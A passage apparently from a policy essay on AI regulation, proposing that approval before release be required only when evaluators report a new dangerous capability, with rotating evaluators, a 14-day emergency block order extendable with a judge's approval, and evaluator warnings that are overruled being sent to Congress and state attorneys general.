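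Requiring approval for every release is safer when a test runs late, but it delays harmless models whenever the agency is short of staff. A narrower version would require approval only when an evaluator reports a new dangerous capability. For other models, a missed deadline would count as permission. This would give evaluators a lot of influence over which models needed approval, so the agency should rotate them and have a second team check a sample of the models they passed.

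An emergency order should also expire. Federal judges can already issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, usually for no more than 14 days, and can extend it once for the same period. Congress could let the regulator block a model for 14 days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for any extension. In this scenario, an order issued on the planned release date would last until day 35, and the tests would have an 83 per cent chance of being finished by then. One extension would cover the remaining cases. The regulator would have to give the developer its reasons on the first day, which the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic did not do. If the regulator declined to issue an order despite an evaluator's warning, the law could require that the warning be sent to Congress and state attorneys general before the release.
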